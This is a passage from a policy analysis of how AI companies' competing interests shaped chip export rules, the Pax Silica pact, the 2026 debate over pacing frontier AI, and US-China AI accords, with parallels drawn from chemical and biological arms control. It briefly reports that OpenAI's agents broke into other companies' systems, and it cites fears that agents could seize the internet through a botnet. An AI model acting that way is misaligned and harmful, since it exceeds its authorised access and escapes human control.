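These terms are likely to divide cloud providers by nationality. An American provider with a data centre in Malaysia may lose large Chinese customers, but it can still import chips for its other customers without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The licence requirement could raise rivals' costs as Salop and Scheffman described, whether or not any American provider asked for it. Nvidia loses from both restrictions, since it sells chips to local providers as well as to companies that serve Chinese customers.

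Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January. Morrison Foerster suggest that firms object to the limit and to the method for combining data centres. The comments could be good evidence of what companies want, because a request to change a particular number reveals more about a firm's interests than an endorsement of American leadership in AI.

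### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day BIS announced the rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact on AI supply chains, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of an initiative called Pax Silica. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) explains that the State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to compete with China by building a coalition of trusted partners. The declaration is a club agreement, meaning one limited to a group of like-minded states.

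Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's terms, citing a State Department release. The signatories agree to protect infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and sensitive technologies whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. These technologies include the materials, software and know-how needed to make chips. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

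The AI security agreement between the U.S. and nine other countries is not binding. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no automatic trade bans and no treaty-like legal obligations. The agreement does not name China either. The initiative's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is even vaguer. Its signatories "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", and promise to "endeavor to provide access" to technology for trusted partners.

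Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, are two of the most important places in chip production, but neither was among the first ten signatories in San Francisco. Taiwan does take part in Pax Silica, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden would sign the following week, as 박 (2026) reported for a South Korean news site in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, still counted nine partners of the United States and called the group "an exclusive small circle".

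Singapore's case shows how little the signatories had committed to. It joined a pact that promised cooperation among trusted partners on the same day that the United States announced new licence requirements for chips going to Singapore. Membership didn't exempt Singapore from those requirements, although a cloud provider operating there would be exempt if it had its headquarters in the United States.

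Pax Silica also mostly promotes AI. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said at the time that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports.

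Companies had little to fight about, since the pact did not require them to redesign chips or turn away customers. Neither Radar Digital nor 박 quotes a company on the signing. Some companies stood to gain from the pact. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, although Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it the government had committed. Bean adds that officials hoped to bring in investors from Japan, Singapore and the Emirates.

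One Pax Silica project might eventually help enforce chip controls. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify high-value cargo passing through Panama by comparing shipping records with customs declarations. Bean thinks such data could help officials catch illegal chip exports. The system would track shipments, not individual chips, so it couldn't follow a chip once somebody unpacked and resold it. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

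The San Francisco Declaration is weak evidence for business conflict theory. Governments quickly reached an agreement on AI hardware, without waiting for the industry to divide, because the agreement cost firms almost nothing. The declaration would become a better test of the theory if a working group proposed a common licensing rule or a shared register of chips.

### Nvidia's standing in Washington

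Nvidia's political position came under strain the same month. Huang resigned on 12 November amid pressure over his private life, and the board unanimously reinstated him eleven days later. The board said input from senior levels of the government had made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump called the decision "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

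The remote-access rule came out while Huang was away, but the timing alone is weak evidence of whether Nvidia had lost influence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and rules this detailed take time to write.

The board's statement is more informative because it shows that Nvidia needs the government's reassurance before it can choose its own chief executive. Washington depends on Nvidia for the chips that American AI runs on, which gives the firm structural power, but Nvidia also depends on Washington for every licence to sell to China. Huang's access to Trump helped him against the GAIN AI Act, but it may be less useful against a measure that the president wants, such as an agreement negotiated with Beijing.

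### Whether cloud providers form a separate camp

Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the largest cloud providers, buy Nvidia's chips and also design competing chips of their own. They own parts of AI labs that rent chips from them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, Google also owns shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025. All three providers also host open models.

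Microsoft has sided both with and against Nvidia, but its positions all suit a company that wants plenty of chips, the freedom to install them near its customers and many models to run on them. In February 2025 it joined Nvidia in criticising the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule limited the data centres it could build in countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Nine months later it supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. In July 2026 it sided with Nvidia again in the open-weights letter.

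Amazon has similar interests, but Google's are less clear. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had taken no position on the GAIN AI Act. Google had less need for priority access to Nvidia's chips because it runs much of its AI on its own TPUs. It has mostly rented these out from its own data centres, so it already knows where they are. Nvidia sells through server manufacturers and other intermediaries and can lose track of a chip after the first sale. A location rule would therefore burden Google less than Nvidia, although that advantage shrinks as Google places more TPUs in other companies' data centres.

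Cloud providers tend to unite over particular provisions. They share an interest in priority for American buyers and exemptions for American owners, but much less of one in whether governments should limit AI development at all. A negotiator could probably win their support for tracking chips by letting them install registered chips abroad without further licences. The same offer would do little to win their support for a cap on computing power, because a cap would limit the product they sell.

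## The 2026 dispute over pacing and the accords between the United States and China

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, by agreement or by law, for example through a cap on computing power. In the second half of 2026, some leading AI companies asked for pacing while others resisted it, and the United States and China announced two sets of understandings on AI. Business conflict theory would predict roughly this sequence. But the governments agreed to much less than the companies had asked for, and they would probably have agreed to it anyway.

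### Calls for a slowdown in June and July

In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the G7, a group of rich democracies, to call for an American-led coalition on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for coordination among democratic countries in an essay that month, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A coalition of democracies would be a club agreement, and China, home to the labs' main foreign competitors, would have no part in writing its rules.

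OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that society may need more time if AI begins to automate AI research, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

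An early version of the open letter had 1,171 signatures. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, saying in a statement that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

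Meta employees signed too, on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for giving everyone access to superintelligence. The disagreement therefore existed within companies as well as between them. Researchers who can easily find another job may have more influence over their employer than most workers, but they don't control its lobbying.

### Amodei's September essay

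In mid-September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that more capable agents like those in the OpenAI incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

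His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

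Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

For the last step, Amodei described three levels of international agreement. Governments could ban narrow dangerous uses of AI, share the testing of models before release, or set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A ban on uses that few customers pay for would cost most developers almost nothing. Shared testing would delay launches. A speed limit would restrict the research on which the leading labs compete, and it would be the hardest to verify because that research happens inside companies before there is a product to test.

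Anthropic also had a commercial interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A limit that slowed every developer equally would help it stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". But commercial interest is probably not the whole explanation, because accepting evaluators is a burden and a promise of slower progress is unlikely to attract investors.

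### Why a lab might want a limit on itself

The labs' problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In a hypothetical example, two labs can each race or pace themselves. The table shows the first lab's gain in each case, adjusted for the risk of a serious accident.

| | The other lab paces itself | The other lab races |
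|---|---|---|
| First lab paces itself | 8 | 2 |
| First lab races | 10 | 5 |

Each lab gains more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 5 each instead of 8. If a government fined any lab that raced more than 3, each lab would gain more by pacing, whatever the other did. The labs cannot easily solve the problem themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

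Now suppose a third developer, in a country outside the agreement, keeps racing and wins customers from both labs while they hold back. If pacing together is then worth only 4 to each, both would rather race and gain 5. A lab in this position could sincerely support a worldwide limit and still oppose a national one.

### How other executives responded

Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf. Altman had already gone further on diplomacy. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he had called for American regulation and an agreement between the United States and China the week before. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the September call, according to a December Axios article.

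The clearest public record for some of the others comes from a White House meeting on 29 September, where six companies signed a voluntary safety pact (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence in the technology at the meeting.

| Executive | Position | Commercial interest |
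|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Favourable to the essay; wanted a compact with China | Could slow down without losing customers to competitors |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Backed the September call | The same, though Google also sells computing power |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Favourable to the essay | Might catch up if the strongest labs slowed down |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Microsoft was not among the six signatories of the White House pact | Sells computing power and owns part of OpenAI |
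| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a fixed review period in August; Meta signed the pact in September | Wants to catch up and earns most of its money from advertising |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Nvidia signed the pact; Huang called safety the way to earn trust | Sells more chips when developers race |

The pact did not require a slowdown, so signing it does not show that Meta or Nvidia wanted one. Microsoft's absence from the pact is also not evidence that Nadella opposed pacing.

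On pacing, the three strongest American labs were on the same side, although they compete for the same customers. Companies that sell to the labs or are trying to overtake them had more reason to resist. Business conflict theory can explain this alignment fairly well, except for Musk, whose company was also behind. He may have expected a limit that restricted only the leaders.

Praising an essay commits a company to nothing, so its actions are better evidence of what it would accept. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reports. Delaying a listing is a bigger sacrifice than making a favourable comment, but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was not giving up access to money.

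### The November essay and Sacks's objection

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

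The wait shows why China matters so much to the plan. Suppose the best American lab is six months ahead of its best Chinese competitor and waits 90 days between major models. Two waits use up that lead unless the Chinese lab also waits 90 days each time, in which case the American lab stays six months ahead.

Chinese leaders are unlikely to find the second outcome attractive. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei's combination of talks and export controls would give American negotiators something to bargain with, but only if they were prepared to relax the controls in return. Otherwise, Beijing would have less reason to accept a limit.

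David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who had earlier attacked compulsory testing, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His objection has some merit because evaluators and audits cost small developers more in proportion to their revenue. Whether the wait would also favor the leading labs depends on where the law sets its threshold. A wait that applied only to the most capable models would slow those labs, including Anthropic, while their competitors caught up, but one that applied to every developer's rate of improvement would protect the leaders from being overtaken.

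### What Washington was willing to accept

The American government had rejected a slowdown before Amodei's first essay came out. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a prisoner's dilemma with China. Taken literally, it is an argument against the United States pausing alone, and it would be much weaker if China agreed to pause too. But Trump's objection was broader. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and he made American dominance in AI central to his presidency.

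The government responded to the domestic dispute with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It refers only vaguely to future laws.

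Companies that disagreed about pacing could all sign the pact because it did not settle how to handle pacing. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The theory explains how a divided industry can help a government that wants a binding rule. Such a government could have used Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as allies against the reluctant companies. The Trump administration did not want a binding rule and instead found terms that every company could accept.

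### The September accord on a dialogue and a channel

Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government also announced both.

The two governments' accounts differed slightly. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI. The Americans said the next exchange would happen by November, while Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that it would happen in November.

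The missing definitions were more serious. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the fact sheet did not define an incident. A hacking attack by escaped agents might qualify, or perhaps only an event that one state could mistake for an attack by the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government promised to test a model, delay a release or limit training.

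The White House also tried to keep the dialogue from expanding. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that Washington had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios left room for voluntary cooperation and perhaps for narrow deals between the two governments. But his statement is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate, and Amodei's speed limit would need some way to verify compliance.

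### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

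Those two phrases differ in scope. Armed forces use software to help make many small decisions, such as which radar signals to show an operator first, and a rule covering all of them would be far stricter than a rule for major operations. The meaning of "involvement" is also unclear. It could require a commander to approve every strike, or only to set the targets in advance and keep the power to call off the attack. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

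The Chinese account was less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua report, says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military agreement. Outsiders therefore have only one government's spoken summary of such an agreement and no agreed text, though the omission does not show that Bessent invented it.

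BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They talked about superintelligence but did not discuss what the word meant. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions whether the dialogue's promised November meeting had taken place.

| Understanding | What the governments announced | What they left undefined | Cost to AI companies |
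|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | The two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Any goal beyond exchanging views | None |
| Incident channel, September | They will set up a way to communicate about AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must report | None until the governments define an incident |
| Military AI, November | By Bessent's account, humans will be involved in military decisions | Which decisions, and what involvement means | Little, except perhaps for makers of autonomous weapons |
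| "Minimum guardrails", November | By BigGo Finance's account, the leaders agreed to establish them | What the guardrails are | None so far |

These political accords are vague and need no ratification, but they may still be useful, because a communication channel can prevent misunderstandings without restricting either country's behaviour. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) that the September steps mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

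### Whether the companies' split contributed

The timing fits the theory. The leading labs called for pacing, Altman proposed a compact with Beijing, and Bessent began working on the incident channel with Chinese officials about a week later. The July employee statement had asked the American government to support an international effort. When several of the country's most valuable companies say publicly that AI needs international rules, a president has less reason to fear that the industry will accuse him of weakness for talking to China about AI.

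But the two governments had begun discussing AI well before the September essay. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends the same principle to other military decisions. Officials discussed AI again in Chengdu in July 2026, where the Americans complained about distillation. Both governments spoke of the "next" exchange when they announced their dialogue, which suggests they did not regard it as entirely new.

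The history of the channel itself is less clear, and the dates do not rule out an influence from companies or campaigners. Berkowitz traces Bessent's work on it to the weekend before the summit, after Altman's proposal and Amodei's essay. The Center for American Progress had also recommended an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It also wanted the governments to define which threats from frontier AI would make them slow down, which they did not do.

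The content of the understandings is stronger evidence that the labs' campaign did not influence them. The September accord brings companies no gains or losses. No company pays for tests, delays products or loses customers because of it. Even a united industry would have had no reason to block it, so governments did not need the industry to be divided. If the campaign had had an influence, the text would probably include at least a small step towards pacing, such as a joint study of how to verify a limit on training. Kratsios warned against going much further than dialogue.

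Officials also had their own motives. Stan reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The July break-ins made such incidents easier to imagine, and may have prompted both the companies' campaign and the governments' talks. The ozone hole had a similar effect in 1985, when it both worried governments and weakened DuPont's case for waiting.

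Trade gave both leaders a reason to announce cooperation. At the September summit they also agreed to continue work on military crisis communications and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. Before Shenzhen, the tariff cuts were still unfinished and a trade truce was due to expire in January. An AI channel was easy to add to these packages because it required no concessions on tariffs or chips from either side.

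The split among companies therefore probably did little to produce the accords. The labs may have helped to move AI up the agenda by agreeing with each other about the danger, but their dispute with Meta or Nvidia had no visible effect. The dispute might begin to matter if officials tried to define an incident. A definition that covered OpenAI's July break-ins could oblige Washington to tell Beijing about failures inside an American lab, and companies would then want to protect their secrets and reputations. Open-weight developers might object even more strongly, since an incident could involve an altered copy of their model that they had never seen.

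### Governments that act apart from their firms

Business conflict theory works best where companies can organise, criticise their government and join forces with its opponents. Companies in China have much less freedom to do this. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as being under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. Anthropic has an interest in this description, which it uses to argue for export controls on its competitors, but the Chinese government can certainly overrule companies. In September 2025, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. The government wanted a domestic chip industry, even though the companies had wanted Nvidia's chips.

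Chinese companies still have some influence. Kennedy (2005), in *The Business of Lobbying in China*, studied steel, consumer electronics and software and found that companies regularly lobbied officials and sometimes changed policy. More recently, in April 2023, the internet regulator published strict draft rules for generative AI and invited comments. The final version in July was considerably looser and exempted systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public. Companies were not the only critics of the draft, and the government had its own reasons to want a competitive industry, so it is uncertain how much of the change was due to companies.

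This influence differs from DuPont's. A Chinese developer may persuade a ministry that a rule is impractical, but it is unlikely to announce that its government's negotiating position is wrong. A forecaster might therefore miss a split between, say, Moonshot and Alibaba over shared testing. And if Xi decided that an agreement served China, companies that disliked it would have no independent legislature to stop it, the way the American Senate stopped the Kyoto Protocol.

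The ozone negotiators dealt with a more extreme case in the Soviet Union, where the state owned the CFC factories. With no independent producer to win over, they offered terms to the planners. A clause in the Montreal Protocol let the Soviet Union count production from factories it was already building under its five-year plan. For China, the equivalent might be access to chips, or a limit delayed long enough for Chinese labs to catch up.

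The labs' campaign may have made Chinese leaders more suspicious. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated Anthropic's position as a call for a global pause and concluded that the public and the industry had received it less well than the company expected. One commentary does not establish what Chinese leaders think, but they could reasonably doubt a limit proposed by a company that also wants to restrict their supply of chips.

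The American government also acted independently of its companies, although they are free to lobby it. It refused the slowdown that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that it tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The tighter controls hurt Nvidia. Bessent saw no contradiction between them and the military understanding. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

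A structuralist would reply that the government, which depends on AI companies for growth and an advantage over China, was still protecting business. That would explain why Trump rejected a slowdown. But the best-placed companies were asking for limits, and their importance to the economy did not help them. Structural power seems to have protected the pace of investment in AI more than the wishes of the companies making the investments.

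## Which divisions would favour which agreements

The accords of September and November 2026 did not need support from business because they placed almost no burden on companies. A stricter agreement would burden some companies heavily, but which ones depends on the rule. Closed-model labs might welcome a limit on open weights, but a limit on the speed of AI research would constrain those same labs. A split among AI companies can therefore make one agreement more likely and another less likely.

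### Agreements that cost companies little

Almost any company could support the incident channel as it stood in November, because its terms were vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the governments settled such details, labs would have to disclose embarrassing failures, while companies exposed to an attack would benefit from an early warning. Intelligence agencies might be the strongest opponents, because an alert can reveal what they can detect.

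Amodei considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses the most feasible of the stricter agreements he has proposed. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he would ban both producing biological weapons with AI and allowing users to do so. A ban on producing these weapons would place almost no burden on developers. But open-weight developers cannot control copies of their models, so they would probably resist a ban on allowing users to produce the weapons, which could in effect limit open weights. Armed forces carry out cyberattacks themselves, so they might also object if governments extended the ban to such attacks.

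### Shared testing before release

The largest labs agree on testing more than on any other measure that would cost them money. In the summer of 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and Altman each published a plan in which independent outsiders would test the most capable models before release. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that they disagreed about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body. Altman proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would use access to models and markets as leverage.

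In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes testing only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The dangers he would test for include automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He says coordinating the rules internationally would make them less burdensome, because companies could comply with compatible standards. This is the saving from a common standard in the net-gain formula, and it is largest for a lab that sells in many countries. A start-up that sells in one country saves nothing, and it also lacks the lawyers and security teams that the big labs already employ.

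Business conflict theory therefore predicts that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would support shared testing and that small and open-weight developers would oppose it. Microsoft could support or oppose it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded favourably to Hassabis's plan, but the company also sells access to open models.

The two governments may already be moving in this direction. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing methods does not oblige anyone to use them. Companies would have reason to disagree about them only if the governments made them a compulsory standard, and either government could refuse.

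### Open weights, chips and the speed of research

A limit on releasing open weights would have the fewest supporters. Only closed-model labs would clearly gain, and none of the big American ones has asked for a ban. China could block a limit by staying out, since most of its leading developers publish their weights. An agreement is more likely to limit open weights through a testing rule, which could stop developers from publishing a model that failed.

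Who would support tracking chips and large computing runs depends on how governments use the information. If they use it to keep chips out of China, Nvidia loses customers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors fall behind. If they use it to verify a limit that China has also accepted, Nvidia might be able to sell registered chips there openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but leave people free to use current, safe applications. Nvidia's gain would still be uncertain, because a cap on training would also reduce total demand for chips.

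A limit on how fast AI can improve AI would make the leading labs give up some of their most valuable research and would reduce chipmakers' and cloud providers' sales. The labs might still support it to escape a race with each other. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles. But this limit would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but not the experiments inside a lab.

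The White House is the most obvious obstacle, because it argues that China would not slow down too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. That is true only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying American models, which is disputed.

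The table lists the likely coalitions. "S" marks a position that companies or governments have stated, and "I" marks one inferred from their business or interests.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who gains | Who could block it | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Labs with failures to report (I) | Companies that receive a warning (I) | Intelligence agencies (I) | Nearly all companies, until governments define an incident (I) |
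| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Open-weight developers, if the ban covers allowing a use (I) | Closed-model labs that already filter requests (I) | Armed forces, if the ban covers cyberattacks (I) | Anthropic (S) and most others (I) |
| Shared testing before release | Small and open-weight developers (I) | Large labs that sell in many countries (I) | The White House, the Senate or Beijing (I) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for testing (S); Meta against a fixed review period (S) |
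| Limits on open weights | Open-weight developers and their users (I) | Closed-model labs (I) | Beijing (I) | Hundreds of companies against early restrictions (S); no big American lab for a ban (S) |
| Tracking of chips and computing runs | Chipmakers, especially Nvidia (I) | Closed-model labs and exempt cloud providers (I) | Nvidia's allies in Washington, or Beijing (I) | Anthropic for stricter export controls (S); Nvidia against them (S) |
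| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Leading labs, chipmakers and cloud providers (I) | Labs that want to escape a race (I) | The White House, which rejects a slowdown (S), or Beijing (I) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for some form of pacing (S); chipmakers against it (I) |

The inferred positions are the least reliable part of the table. Musk's support for a slowdown, for example, would have been hard to predict from his company's competitive position.

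### When companies accept inspectors

Testing, tracking and a speed limit would all require companies to let outsiders see things they normally keep secret. Two arms-control treaties suggest when companies accept this.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects commercial plants that handle chemicals useful for making them to international inspection. The American chemical industry supported it. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, traces this support to 1978, when American negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise them. The industry helped write the inspection rules, including "managed access", which lets a plant negotiate what inspectors see. Managers may, for example, lock up documents or cover sensitive equipment. Tucker considers the association's endorsement crucial to the Senate's approval of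 the treaty.

The treaty also required little of most companies. In a fact sheet reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the White House estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies. Some 1,800 of them would only have to tick a box to describe what they made, and about 140 could expect routine inspections. The White House was campaigning for ratification, so it had reason to understate the burden. Opponents argued that inspections would expose trade secrets and hurt small manufacturers most, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues*. But an association of more than 260 mostly small manufacturers also supported ratification.

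Staying out of the treaty would have been expensive, because members may not sell certain chemicals to countries that have not joined. Tucker explains in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2007) that negotiators intended these limits mainly to penalise countries that refused to join. Members had to stop selling the most dangerous chemicals to non-members immediately, and a second group, with limited commercial uses, from April 2000. They considered banning sales of a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, but did not do so. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million in sales a year if the United States did not ratify. Chemical companies were therefore weighing the cost of inspections against the cost of losing customers.

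The drug industry took a different view of inspections for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would add them. PhRMA, the main association of American drug companies, said it supported the convention's aims but feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets and that false accusations would ruin companies' reputations. Tucker's example of a trade secret is the genetically engineered microbe that produces human insulin, whose DNA sequences had been valued at more than $1 billion.

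PhRMA wanted inspectors to visit only after a specific allegation, and only if three-quarters of the states on a governing council approved. In a council of 40 states, 11 could block an inspection. Governments that worried more about cheating wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them. Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld that drug industry leaders had also written to President Clinton's national security adviser to oppose a gentler measure, "clarification visits" to resolve errors and gaps in a country's declarations.

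PhRMA had supported the chemical treaty, so it was not against arms control in general. One reason it treated biological weapons differently is that inspections could reveal less about them. A useful quantity of a chemical weapon weighs tons and requires a large plant, whereas a few kilograms of dried anthrax can be enough for a biological weapon. A company can grow the bacteria in a 50-litre vessel with the same equipment that makes vaccines, beer or yogurt. Inspections would have burdened drug companies more than chemical companies and given governments less assurance.

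The American government also handled the drug industry badly. A Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had already made companies wary of foreign inspectors, yet officials developed a new negotiating position in January 1998 without consulting PhRMA.

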